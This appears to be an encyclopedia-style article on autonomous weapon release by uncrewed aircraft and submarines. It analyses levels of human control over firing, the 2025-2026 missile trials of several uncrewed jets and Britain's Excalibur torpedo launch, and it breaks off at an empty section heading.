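# Autonomous weapon release by uncrewed underwater and aerial vehicles

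## What weapon release is and who can decide it

Uncrewed vehicles are aircraft, boats and submarines with nobody on board. A person may steer them remotely, or their own software may do it, and some now carry missiles, bombs or torpedoes. Weapon release is the moment when such a vehicle launches or drops a weapon. For years, nearly every release from an uncrewed aircraft was controlled by a crew on the ground, who watched a video feed, put the aiming mark on a target and pressed a button. Newer vehicles have software that can do most of that crew's work. It is still an open question whether they will also release weapons without a human order for the particular attack, and under what conditions.

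Two American uncrewed jets fired air-to-air missiles in 2026, the second at the end of November. Turkey and Australia had already made similar shots with their own jets (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons*). At sea, a British uncrewed submarine launched a heavyweight torpedo off Scotland on 13 September (Allison, 2026, *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*). American officials say that humans keep the firing decision. In its press release on the first American shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the US Air Force promised that its uncrewed jets "will not autonomously employ weapons". But in the same release, a general praised the jets' ability to "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true only if "employ"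 and "execute" refer to different parts of an attack.

The American jets are collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), built to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. Anduril makes the YFQ-44A and General Atomics the YFQ-42A. The British submarine, Excalibur, is an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV), a submersible that runs under remote control or on its own software. It is 12 metres long and displaces 19 tonnes. When the Royal Navy (2025) unveiled it as an experimental vessel, it was the largest UUV the service had tried. Other weapons are harder to classify as vehicles or munitions. A one-way attack drone carries its warhead into the target and explodes with it, so it never releases a weapon. A torpedo mine lies on the seabed or at a mooring and launches a homing torpedo when its sensors detect a target.

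### The steps of an attack

Military writers usually describe an attack as a chain of steps. The American version is find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses it to sort out what software does in a weapon. A finer division helps for uncrewed vehicles, because "target" combines several judgements and "engage" covers both the launch and the weapon's run to the target. Eight steps are enough: detect, track, classify, identify, decide, release, guide and assess.

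An uncrewed submarine listening in a strait might use its hydrophones (underwater microphones) to pick up a faint, regular beat above the background noise. Software routinely does this step, called detection. Someone still has to set the threshold, and setting it low enough to catch quiet ships produces more false alarms.

Tracking joins repeated detections into a path. Sonar that only listens gives a direction but no distance, so the software must estimate range from how the bearing changes as the submarine moves. Tracking is easier for aircraft because radar measures range directly and other aircraft or ground stations can send tracks by radio.

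Classifying the contact means saying what type of thing it is. The rhythm of the propeller and the hum of the machinery may fit a large merchant ship better than a warship. Software can compare the sound with a library of recordings and return a probability for each type.

Identification goes further and is much harder, because it must establish which ship it is, or at least whose. A freighter sounds much the same whether it carries grain or ammunition, and the sound does not indicate which flag it flies. Software can match a sound to a particular vessel if it has good recordings of that vessel. In the air, friendly aircraft can answer a coded radio challenge, though a missing answer does not prove that an aircraft is hostile.

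The next step is deciding whether to attack. Much of what matters here is outside the sensor data, such as the orders in force, who else is nearby, and whether sinking the ship is worth the harm to the people on it. Software can test conditions that somebody wrote in advance. Lundgren and Wood argue that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a sense that matters for law or ethics. Even if that view is too strict, whoever wrote the conditions weighed these considerations before the ship appeared.

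During the release itself, the vehicle passes target data to the weapon, opens a bay or a tube and lets the weapon go. Machines handle most of this on crewed ships and aircraft too. The Excalibur trial mainly concerned this step, since it was meant to prove that the connections between an American torpedo and a British vehicle worked.

After release, the weapon may steer by its own sensors, take corrections from the vehicle that launched it, or do one and then the other. An upgrade of Spearfish, the Royal Navy's heavyweight torpedo, included a better data link between the torpedo and the launching vessel, according to ASDNews' *Upgraded Spearfish Torpedo Successfully Completes in Water Trial* (2015). Such a link gives the crew some control over the torpedo after launch.

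Assessment means judging whether the weapon hit and whether to fire again. A drone's camera may show wreckage, but the submarine in the strait has only sound to judge by. It might hear an explosion and then no more propeller beat. Software can detect that the beat has stopped, but this could also happen because the ship has shut down its engines.

Because software can take over only some of these steps, Lundgren and Wood recommend describing autonomy function by function instead of calling a whole vehicle autonomous. They add that the steps carry different risks. They worry much less about software that tracks a target a human has identified than about software that finds the target and hands it to a human to track. The same concern applies to the firing decision, because a person who decides at the fifth step relies on what the software did in the first four. If the software has labelled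 a ferry as a troopship, even a careful person could decide to sink it.

### Launching and homing

News reports often confuse two kinds of autonomy. A vehicle may launch a weapon without an order, or a weapon may steer itself to its target after launch, which engineers call homing.

The YFQ-44A test shows the difference between a missile's homing and the decision to launch it. *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, as saying that the missile did more than leave the aircraft and that "it was tracking the target," which describes homing. An Anduril executive said that the company's software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired as instructed. A human had therefore chosen the attack before the missile's own guidance began. The target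 was digital rather than a physical aircraft, and *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports the same of the November shot. The Australian jet hit a real target drone, so its trial is better evidence that the whole chain works against a physical object. None of these tests shows whether software could be trusted with the decision to fire.

Homing is also much older than any of these vehicles. When the crewed submarine HMS Audacious fired five Spearfish torpedoes on a test range in the Bahamas, the Royal Navy used countermeasures to challenge their homing. The torpedoes guided themselves after the crew had decided to launch each one. A drone could also release a weapon autonomously without homing, as it would if its software picked a target and dropped an unguided bomb on it.

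The distinction is less clear for anti-radiation missiles, which steer towards radar transmissions. A crew can fire one at an area where it expects enemy radars without knowing which of them will be switched on. The crew decides to launch, but the missile's seeker determines which radar it hits. Lundgren and Wood count such missiles among the decades-old weapons that already meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. For any homing weapon, it therefore matters whether a human had a particular object in mind at launch or only a region and a type of target.

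### Five levels of control

The word "autonomous" can't express all of this by itself, partly because governments define it to suit themselves. Lundgren and Wood cite a 2017 British doctrine paper that reserved the word for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". By that standard, Britain and every other country could say they had no fully autonomous weapons. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, treat autonomy as a spectrum, as researchers commonly do. Dividing that spectrum into five levels of control over release is enough for most purposes, and the contact in the strait can illustrate each level.

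At level 1, a human aims and fires. The submarine relays its recordings to an operator, who identifies the ship, steers the submarine into position and triggers the launch. Crews of remotely piloted aircraft such as the American Reaper have long worked this way.

At Level 2, a human chooses the target and the machine carries out the attack. For example, the operator studies a contact, concludes that it is an enemy supply ship and orders an attack. The vehicle then plots an approach, waits for a good firing position and launches its weapon. If time passes between the order and the release, a fishing boat could get in the way, so it matters whether the operator can still call off the attack.

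At level 3 the software classifies the contact as a supply ship, attaches a confidence of perhaps 90 per cent and recommends that the operator attack. The weapon is released only if the operator approves, so the operator formally has as much power as at level 2. But an operator who has approved forty sound recommendations in a row may not look very hard at the next one, and an operator with two minutes to answer may be unable to check it.

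Level 4 reverses the default. The submarine reports that it will fire in five minutes, and it fires unless the operator forbids it. No reply counts as approval, even if the operator is asleep, busy or out of reach.

At level 5, humans learn of the contact only after the launch, if at all. Before the submarine leaves, they set the permitted area, time period, target types and any other conditions. If the software finds that the contact meets them all, the submarine launches its weapon.

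The first three levels are release on command, since the vehicle launches only after a human orders that particular attack. Levels 4 and 5 are autonomous release. The US Defense Department makes the same distinction. It calls a weapon system semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it.

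Many writers instead describe human control in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire without that person's action, which covers levels 1 to 3, and "on the loop" when supervising a weapon that fires unless stopped, which is level 4. At level 5 the human is "out of the loop". Usage varies. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes a rifle that times its own shot at a target a human has chosen as an on-the-loop weapon, but it would be level 2 here. The entry classes sentry guns, the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome air defence system as out of the loop even though people can switch them off, reasoning that no human can monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed. It concludes that "on" and "out of" differ only in degree. That seems right, because the usefulness of a veto depends on how much time and information the supervisor has,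 and against an incoming missile the supervisor may have very little.

The Air Force's two statements are consistent at level 2, where a pilot chooses the target and the aircraft carries out the launch sequence within limits the pilot has set. Anduril's account of the YFQ-44A test describes this arrangement. However, the phrase about pilot-defined parameters could also describe level 5 if the parameters came to include "any hostile fighter in this box for the next twenty minutes". The Air Force's explicit promise about human release currently rules this out, but that promise is a policy, and nothing in the aircraft's ability to run the launch sequence enforces it.

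Some military thinkers regard level 5 as less of a break from existing practice than it looks. Hepworth and colleagues distinguish command, which includes responsibility, authority and accountability, from control, which concerns execution. Officers already give subordinates a purpose and some constraints, then let them decide how to proceed. Hepworth and colleagues propose a standard of "meaningful human command" because they find the popular alternative, "meaningful human control", too close to micromanagement. That standard requires, roughly, that a human understand a particular use of force and be able to direct or stop it. But command of this kind relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order. A lieutenant who found the supply ship crowded with refugees would see that the order no longer fitted, whereas software would hold fire only if someone had listed refugees among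 the conditions and the sensors could detect them. Hepworth and colleagues concede that several principles of military command apply to machines only in part.

### Why the air and the sea differ

An aircraft usually has a radio link. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October an F-22 pilot gave high-level directions to an uncrewed FQ-44 while both were flying. Anduril described the YFQ-44A's missile shot as a strike beyond line of sight. Before that shot, the Air Force had checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. With such a link, levels 1 to 4 are all workable, and a promise that a human will be in charge of release is easy to keep in ordinary conditions.

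A submerged vehicle usually has no such link, because seawater absorbs radio waves and sound carries far less data. Long-distance communication is routine for uncrewed aircraft, but in August 2025 the Royal Navy (2025) announced as an achievement that it had communicated with Excalibur while the vehicle was submerged on the other side of the world.

Aircraft are normally in contact and submarines normally are not, but there are exceptions. Aircraft sometimes lose contact because enemies jam radio, and Hepworth and colleagues list scarce bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the ordinary problems of military robots. A submarine can come up and raise an antenna, but it risks being detected.

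Slow or lost communication affects each level differently. At levels 1 to 3, the vehicle must send evidence out and receive an order back before it fires. If the exchange takes an hour, a supply ship making 12 knots has moved 12 nautical miles, and the submarine may have lost track of it. If the link fails altogether, a vehicle at these levels does not fire. At level 4 it can still fire, because a supervisor who does not receive the warning cannot forbid the launch. A submerged vehicle at level 4 is therefore at level 5 for as long as it is out of contact.

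A navy that wants its uncrewed submarines to fire while submerged can also give the order before they leave. If an operator names a particular ship, a human has still chosen the target, just earlier. An order to attack "any warship in the strait this week" is a set of preset limits. Other orders fall between these two, such as "the two frigates that sailed on Tuesday", and the looser the wording, the more identifying the software has to do.

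## Uncrewed combat aircraft that fire missiles on a human's order

The Predator, a slow propeller plane that General Atomics had designed for surveillance, was the first uncrewed aircraft to fire guided missiles regularly in war. The US Air Force test-fired Hellfire missiles from one in February 2001, and armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan that October. A pilot and a sensor operator controlled each aircraft from consoles on the ground, usually over a satellite link. To attack, the sensor operator held a laser spot on the target, the pilot pulled the trigger, and the missile steered towards the reflected light. This is level 1 control, where a human aims and fires.

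The Predator's satellite link delayed the picture and the crew's commands by a second or more. The delay hardly mattered against a parked truck, but it is a serious handicap against another aircraft. The Predator was also slow. In December 2002, an Iraqi MiG-25 shot down a Predator whose crew had tried to defend it with a Stinger missile. An uncrewed aircraft meant for air combat has to do more of its own flying, so that its operator can give orders such as "attack that one" and leave the turning and aiming to software.

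The jets in the recent trials fired long-range, radar-guided missiles. The aircraft passes the target's track to the missile, which flies towards the point where it expects to meet the target. The American AIM-120 (AMRAAM) can receive corrections by radio in flight and switches on its own small radar for the last stretch. The track may come from the launching aircraft's radar or from another aircraft many miles away, and the order to fire may come from the ground or from a crewed aircraft, so a video of the launch doesn't show where either came from.

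### Turkey and Australia shoot at real targets

Turkey fired first, in late November 2025. The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) gives that date, and TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* reproduces a post about the shot, dated 30 November, by Ahmet Akyol, head of the Turkish electronics company Aselsan. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, puts the shot in December, which cannot be right because the post is earlier.

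Kizilelma, an uncrewed jet built by the Turkish firm Baykar, launched two Turkish-made Gökdoğan missiles, one of them at a physical target drone. That missile destroyed the drone, and video shows the hit. According to Baykar, Kizilelma found and tracked the drone with its own radar. If so, the aircraft needed people only to authorize firing.

Neither TWZ nor The Aviationist identifies who ordered Kizilelma's shot or which link carried the order. A crew at a ground station normally controls the aircraft, so a human most likely gave the order. Even then, the shot could have been at level 1, 2 or 3, since a successful hit looks the same at all of them.

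Australia's trial on 8 December 2025 is much better documented. At the Woomera range in South Australia, a Boeing MQ-28A Ghost Bat carried a single AIM-120 on a pylon under its body. It flew with two crewed Royal Australian Air Force aircraft, an F/A-18F Super Hornet two-seat fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail. The Wedgetail is a converted airliner with a large radar, and its crew watch the airspace and direct other aircraft from consoles in the cabin. The target was a Phoenix, an Australian jet-powered drone.

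Boeing (2025) described the sequence the next day. The three aircraft took off from separate locations. Once they were airborne, an operator aboard the E-7A took "custodianship" of the Ghost Bat, a role that covered safety and oversight of the engagement. The Super Hornet, flying in formation with the Ghost Bat, identified and tracked the target. The three aircraft then shared the targeting data over a link that Boeing did not name. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired. Boeing and the Australian Department of Defence (2025) both reported that the missile destroyed the Phoenix, although the video that The Aviationist examined does not show the impact.

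Early coverage did not make clear whether the Ghost Bat found the target itself. TWZ noticed that photographs from the trial did not show the infrared sensor that at least two other Ghost Bats had carried in the nose, and suspected that the E-7A had supplied the track. Boeing says the Super Hornet supplied it. The Aviationist concluded that the Ghost Bat had served as an off-board release platform for the other two aircraft. That seems fair, since the crewed aircraft handled the steps from detection to the decision to attack, and the Ghost Bat moved into position and launched the missile.

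The trial became known for how little human input it needed, which FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* put at four commands. Boeing's announcement does not list them, but it says the E-7A operator took charge of the aircraft and authorised the engagement. At least the authorisation must have reached the Ghost Bat as a command. The announcement also suggests that the operator supervised the aircraft rather than steering it.

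Giving four commands is a low workload, but the number is poor evidence of who decided to shoot. If one of the four was "destroy that aircraft", a human made the most important decision. A crew that steers by hand for hours may still fire at whatever a computer has marked on the screen. Knowing what the operator could see before authorising the shot, and whether the operator could have cancelled it afterwards, would help more in judging the Australian trial than the number of commands.

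Without a pilot, the ground crew could no longer do some of their usual checks. Sergeant James Howitt, an armament technician who helped load the missile, told the Australian Department of Defence that he was used to working with a pilot and doing checks in the cockpit. He said the team adapted quickly and had to develop new procedures for lifting the missile onto the aircraft. A wing commander involved in the trial said the team had gone from the idea to firing the missile in nine months.

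### The American shots at digital targets

The US Air Force announced the first missile shot by a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) on 15 July 2026. Anduril's YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and fired an AIM-120 at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. An operator ordered the attack after Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, but the company did not disclose which sensor or simulation produced the track. Anduril called the strike "beyond-line-of-sight", which probably means that the operator was too far away for a direct radio signal and used a relay, such as a satellite. The phrase could also mean that the simulated target was over the horizon.

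An Air Force spokesperson called the missile inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, while Breaking Defense called it a live munition. Both may be right, because test missiles often have a working motor and guidance system but carry measuring equipment in place of the warhead. People may call such a missile live because it flies or inert because it can't explode.

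General Wilsbach said the missile was tracking its target, but the target was digital, so the missile's radar could not have received an echo from it. Wilsbach gave no details, but presumably the missile was following target data that the aircraft or the test range supplied. If so, the trial covered the order, the launch and the early part of the missile's flight, but not whether the missile could find a real aircraft at the end. That hardly needed testing, because fighters have fired AIM-120s for decades.

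General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November 2026, firing a missile over the range of the naval air weapons station at China Lake in California. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the missile as live and the target, again, as digital. The YFQ-44A, which has no weapons bay, had fired from a rail under its wing in July. The YFQ-42A carried its missile inside its body, which makes the aircraft harder for radar to detect.

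Before both shots, the Air Force flew each aircraft with inert missiles attached. According to the Air Force release that Rogoway quotes, the YFQ-42A flights tested the aircraft's handling, its data link with the missile, and whether it carried out operator commands precisely. The Air Force published less about the human role in the November shot than Anduril had about the July one. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) focuses on the weapons bay and does not identify who ordered the launch.

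The checks matter because a human order controls the weapon only if the aircraft carries it out correctly. An aircraft that fires late or at the wrong track has departed from the operator's decision, even though nobody gave it authority to choose. Two successful shots are weak evidence that the aircraft will follow orders reliably, particularly when the Air Force arranged the target and the airspace in advance. The aircraft are also still new. Breaking Defense reported that the YFQ-42A returned to flight only in May 2026, after a crash in the California desert had grounded it for a month.

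### The same kind of shot under opposite labels

Boeing called the Australian shot an "autonomous weapon engagement", but an operator authorised it, so it was release on command, at level 2 or level 3. It was level 2 if the operator picked the Phoenix as the target, and level 3 if the operator approved a recommendation from the Ghost Bat's software. Boeing did not specify which in its summary, but level 2 is more likely because the Super Hornet had already identified the target. In either case, "autonomous" can only describe how the aircraft flew and launched the missile.

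Anduril's shot in July had nearly the same structure, but the US Air Force announced it with a promise that its aircraft would not use weapons autonomously. Boeing and the Air Force described the same kind of arrangement in opposite terms because Boeing wants to sell its aircraft by showing how much it can do, whereas the Air Force has to reassure people about what it will let an aircraft do. A reader who relied on these labels would wrongly conclude that Australia, unlike the United States, had handed over the firing decision to the aircraft.

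The Air Force's promise rules out levels 4 and 5. General Dale White's remark about "pilot-defined parameters" is consistent with that promise if it describes level 2, where a pilot has picked the target. The release also calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous", which supports that reading.

The Air Force says, "The decision to release any weapon system remains exclusively with a human operator." This promise covers only the decision to fire. Software could still find a target, classify it as hostile and recommend a shot, as long as the operator approved it. The Air Force could therefore move from level 2 to level 3 while keeping its promise, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which level it was using.

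The next part of the promise is that the operator maintains "command and control of the platform at all times". Taken literally, this depends on the radio link as much as on the operator, and no air force can guarantee that a link will always work.

The same jet could operate at different levels depending on its software and its orders, and photographs and performance figures would not show the change. Breaking Defense reports that Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the software that flies these aircraft, which is contracted separately from the jets.

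### When the radio link fails

At levels 1 to 3, jamming the link before an order arrives should prevent the aircraft from firing. Frank Kendall, when he was Air Force secretary, described an American plan for CCAs to return to base by default if they lose communications. This keeps the promise that a human will order any weapon release, but an enemy could take the aircraft out of the fight by jamming its link. Air forces therefore put much of their effort into keeping the link.

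One approach is to move the operator closer to the drone. A signal between nearby aircraft travels a shorter distance than one from a distant ground station, so it arrives stronger relative to any interference. The October flight in which an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A was the first of its kind (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). F-22s will be the Air Force's first airborne "quarterbacks" for these drones, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026). The Australian arrangement also puts the operator in the air, but the E-7A is a large aircraft that its crew would normally keep well back from enemy fighters.

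Another approach is to give the aircraft more than one route for its messages. In February 2026, General Atomics and the Air Force flew an older uncrewed jet, the MQ-20 Avenger, as a stand-in for a CCA. GA-ASI (2026), the company's aircraft division, reported that the jet could use a tactical data connection through satellites in low orbit. With a large group of such satellites, messages can take another path if one fails. The test also used an infrared sensor, which detects heat without transmitting radar signals.

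The sensor matters as much as the satellite link, because jamming can cut off an aircraft's target data as well as its orders. At Woomera, the Ghost Bat fired using the Super Hornet's track of the target. If the data link had failed earlier, the Ghost Bat would have had no permission to shoot and, as far as the published account shows, no target to shoot at. Kizilelma, which has its own radar, might have lost only the permission. Air forces have good reasons to put better sensors on uncrewed jets, since a jet that can track targets itself is more useful to the crewed aircraft around it. But better sensors also remove a practical obstacle to autonomous release, because a jet that depends on others for its track can do little at level 5, whatever its software permits.

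The case for letting an uncrewed combat aircraft fire without a human order when jammed is strongest in a large war. Suppose several uncrewed jets are defending a crewed E-7A, and the enemy jams their links just before attacking. If the jets go home, the people aboard the E-7A may die, so a commander might prefer to let the jets attack anything that approaches from a certain direction within the next ten minutes. But the jamming would also keep the jets from learning that a friendly fighter was returning by that route, or that an airliner had strayed into the area. Under the Air Force's current promise, the jets would hold fire.

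An operator may order an attack while the link is working and lose contact before the aircraft reaches its firing position. The shot would still be release on command, because the human has chosen the target, but the operator could no longer call it off and would no longer have command and control "at all times". In Boeing's account, the Ghost Bat moved into position before it received authorisation, which keeps the interval between order and shot short. In Anduril's account, the aircraft fired after the operator ordered the attack, but the account does not give the time between the two. A rule that the order expires after a few seconds without contact would preserve more human control than one that keeps it in force until the aircraft has fired. The Air Force's announcements of the two American shots specify neither rule.

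### One person and several jets

Air forces want uncrewed jets partly because they are cheaper than crewed ones. The Air Force says its first two models meet the goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A, which works out to roughly $28 million each. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year* says the jets are meant to add weapons and reduce the risk to aircrews, in what the service calls a "human-machine team". DefenseScoop reported that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink spoke in June of buying more than 150 before the end of the decade, and Rogoway gives a goal of at least 500 by 2032. If every jet needed its own full-time operator, the Air Force would save much less on people than on aircraft.

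In an Australian demonstration in June 2025, six months before the missile shot, a single operator aboard an E-7A took control of two Ghost Bats on a mission against an airborne target, according to Kadidal in *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target*. The Aviationist specifies that the target was simulated. Steve Parker, the head of Boeing's defence business, told reporters that an E-7A had also controlled two real Ghost Bats along with a simulated third.

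Critics of this arrangement argue that the supervisor will end up approving whatever the machines propose. The supervisor may have little time to check each proposal. Suppose an uncrewed jet and a hostile fighter fly towards each other at 300 metres per second each, a little below the speed of sound at sea level. The distance between them shrinks by 36 kilometres in a minute. If four jets each propose a different target during that minute, a supervisor with no other work has 15 seconds for each proposal. A supervisor who is also flying an F-22 has less. The supervisor could ask for more evidence, but the chance to shoot might pass in the meantime, so approving quickly will often look safer.

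In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly apparently failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were in the loop and had authority to refuse, but had little means of independently checking the classification. A pilot could be in the same position when an uncrewed jet classifies a target as hostile.

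In reply, the air forces point first to authority over weapon release, which the US Air Force reserves for a human operator. They also argue that software that takes over the flying leaves the human more attention for the decision to attack. The F-22 pilot in the test Stassis describes, for example, did not have to fly the YFQ-44A as well. Boeing similarly credits these aircraft with "increased operational mass and data exchange for informed decision-making". A pilot who receives tracks from several aircraft may understand the situation better than one who relies on a single radar. Defenders could add that fighter pilots already fire at symbols on a screen when the target is too far away to see, so uncrewed aircraft should be compared with that practice rather than with a perfect human observer.

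This is a reasonable answer to the claim that delegation always weakens control. A Predator's crew had to keep flying the aircraft while they considered whether to fire, and relieving them of that work would probably have helped. But the argument holds only while delegating the flying saves more time than the additional decisions take, which may be true when one operator supervises two jets but not six. Giving the operator the exclusive right to decide does not solve this problem, because they may still lack the time to use it.

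The missile trials offer little evidence about how many jets one person can supervise. Each reported American shot involved one aircraft and one digital target, with no sign that the operator had to choose among several contacts. The June demonstration in Australia was a better test, but two aircraft against one simulated target is still an easy case. A more informative trial would include friendly aircraft that the software had mislabelled as hostile, and would measure how often supervisors caught the error as the number of jets increased. If they rejected most of the false targets with two jets but hardly any with four, an air force would know roughly where the limit lies.

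In Australia's missile trial, a Super Hornet identified the target and an operator on a different aircraft authorised the shot. This should make errors easier to catch, because the person giving permission did not rely on the uncrewed jet to identify what it was attacking. But it took two crewed aircraft to supervise one Ghost Bat with one missile. An air force that wants each pilot to direct several jets will be under pressure to drop the second check or automate it.

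The two American jets are due to take part in Emerald Flag, a December 2026 exercise that the Air Force describes as a step towards bringing them into service. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release only "limited details" afterwards, so the public may not learn how many aircraft each operator supervised or how often anyone refused permission to fire.

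## The torpedo launch from the uncrewed submarine Excalibur

Excalibur launched its torpedo at the British Underwater Test and Evaluation Centre (BUTEC), a naval range off the north-west coast of Scotland. The weapon was a Mk 48, the heavyweight torpedo that American submarines use against ships and other submarines. Boeing and Anduril reported that an operator authorised their missile shots, but the two navies published much less about who triggered the torpedo launch. The trial is therefore better evidence about the engineering than about how the launch was controlled.

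MSubs, a Plymouth firm that specialises in automated submersibles, built Excalibur under Project Cetus, a three-year effort to produce a large uncrewed submarine for experiments. When the Royal Navy named the vessel in May 2025, it planned two years of sea trials and listed safeguarding infrastructure, protecting friendly ships and gathering intelligence as uses, but did not mention weapons. It said that Excalibur, as a demonstrator, would "not perform operational duties". The vehicle could carry "bespoke payloads", however, and sixteen months later it carried a torpedo. An armed vehicle of this kind may differ from an unarmed one only in its software and the payload attached to its hull.

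The torpedo came through Pillar 2 of AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Pillar 2 covers advanced military technology other than nuclear-powered submarines, which belong to the partnership's first part. *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026) reports that a US Navy office for rapid development approved the work in February 2026 under the name Project Broadsword. Its partners included the Royal Navy and an American torpedo centre at Keyport. The launch was also called Trial Iron, which probably refers to the British trial within the American project.

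The whole effort took seven months, according to Udinmwen's *US Navy puts its Mk 48 torpedo on British robotic submarine* (2026). That is quick for joining one country's torpedo to another country's experimental vehicle. The part in Scotland took three weeks, according to Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*.

### Carrying a torpedo without a torpedo tube

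Crewed submarines usually launch heavy torpedoes from tubes built into the hull, which the crew load from inside. Excalibur is only two metres across and has no such tubes. Udinmwen reports that it carried the Mk 48 underneath.

Navies have carried torpedoes outside the hull for more than a century. Some French and Russian submarines of the First World War held them in external frames called drop collars. A closer precedent is the German Seehund of 1944 and 1945, a submarine with a crew of two that carried two torpedoes under its hull. It was about 12 metres long and displaced about 17 tonnes, nearly the same as Excalibur. The launch in Scotland was new because nobody was on board to aim and release the weapon.

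The Mk 48 in the trial weighed 1.7 tonnes, about an eleventh of Excalibur's displacement (Szondy, 2026, *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch*). A torpedo 5.8 metres long and 53 centimetres across displaces up to 1.3 tonnes of seawater, so the water supports most of its weight and the vehicle carries the remaining 400 kilograms or so. Once the torpedo leaves, the vehicle is lighter by that amount and will rise or tilt unless it compensates, for example by taking in water. The same loss would be trivial for a crewed submarine of several thousand tonnes.

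Neither Allison nor Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) describes how the torpedo left the submarine. A vehicle can drop a torpedo so that its engine starts once it is clear of the vehicle, or the torpedo can start its engine first and drive itself out of its holder. In both cases, the torpedo must avoid hitting the vehicle's rudders and propeller.

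Officials told Naval Today that the trial had validated the "mechanical, electrical, and software integration" of the torpedo with the vehicle. The mechanical part is carrying, balancing and releasing the torpedo. The electrical part is a connection that powers the torpedo before launch, carries data in both directions and separates cleanly when the torpedo leaves.

Before launch, someone or something has to confirm that the torpedo is working, set its course, depth and initial search area, and block the launch if a check fails. On a crewed submarine, people do this at consoles connected to the weapon. Shephard reports that engineers fitted Excalibur with a "specialist management system to fire and control" the torpedo. This system presumably took over the same work.

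This connection can cause problems even on a vessel designed for the weapon. Before a crewed submarine launched two old Mk 48s, a team had to make repairs so that the submarine could communicate with the torpedoes. NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ships and their weapons, gave the team an award.

The connection also matters for human control, because any limits that people set must pass through it to reach the weapon. For example, an operator might draw a line on the chart that the torpedo must not cross because a ferry route lies beyond it. If the vehicle's software garbles the coordinates, the torpedo may cross the line even though everyone involved decided correctly. Broadsword tested this kind of connection, which a navy would need to work whatever level of human control it intended.

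### Who ordered the launch

Naval Today, which drew on statements from both governments, does not report who gave the firing order, which link carried it or whether there was a target. The US Navy's remarks in Allison's report are about the interfaces between the torpedo and the vehicle.

A human very probably ordered the launch, since staff at a torpedo range normally clear the water before a firing and somebody has to confirm that it is clear. It is harder to work out how the order reached Excalibur.

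One possibility is the kind of long-distance control that the Royal Navy had tried the year before. In July 2025, during Exercise Talisman Sabre, operators controlled Excalibur while it was submerged in British waters from a centre in Australia, more than 10,000 miles from the vehicle's home port of Plymouth. The Royal Navy did not name the communications link, say how long a message took, or make clear whether the operators steered the vehicle continuously or sent it tasks to carry out.

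Army Recognition's *UK Excalibur Unmanned Submarine first sea trial strengthens AUKUS Maritime projection* called this a breakthrough in autonomous undersea warfare. The distance was probably the easiest part, since satellites and cables routinely carry messages around the world. The difficulty lies in the last stretch, through the water, which the message presumably crossed by sound or through an antenna or relay at the surface.

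According to the same report, Excalibur can operate for more than 30 days. That makes the quality of the link more important, because an order that was sensible when the vehicle left harbour may be badly out of date a month later.

A photograph in Shephard's report shows Excalibur being put into the water off Scotland, so a support team was nearby. At BUTEC, the operators could have sent the launch order through a cable or from a nearby boat, without needing to be in Australia.

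The engineers could also have programmed Excalibur to travel to a point on the range and launch at eleven o'clock. This would not have been autonomous release, because people would have fixed the time, place and direction, leaving the vehicle no target to choose. The launch could still fairly have been called automatic, since nobody would have sent an order at that moment.

Some coverage gave artificial intelligence a much larger role. In *Undersea warfare enters a new era*, an article on the website Irish Dentist, O'Sullivan (2026) wrote that AI "will decide objectives and strategy". The official descriptions of the trial do not support this. The confusion probably arose because the British government announced the launch in the same press release as Prime Minister Andy Burnham's work on AI at the United Nations.

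Naval Today's report helps distinguish the torpedo trial from a partnership on AI and autonomy that Britain and the United States were starting at about the same time. Two defence AI offices, one in each country, will run the partnership, which aims to protect infrastructure and detect threats. The trial was part of a different project with different people in charge.

Excalibur must have used software to hold its depth and course, as any vehicle of its kind does. But software can steer a vehicle to a firing point without controlling whether it fires, as it did on the Ghost Bat at Woomera.

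### Steering the torpedo after launch

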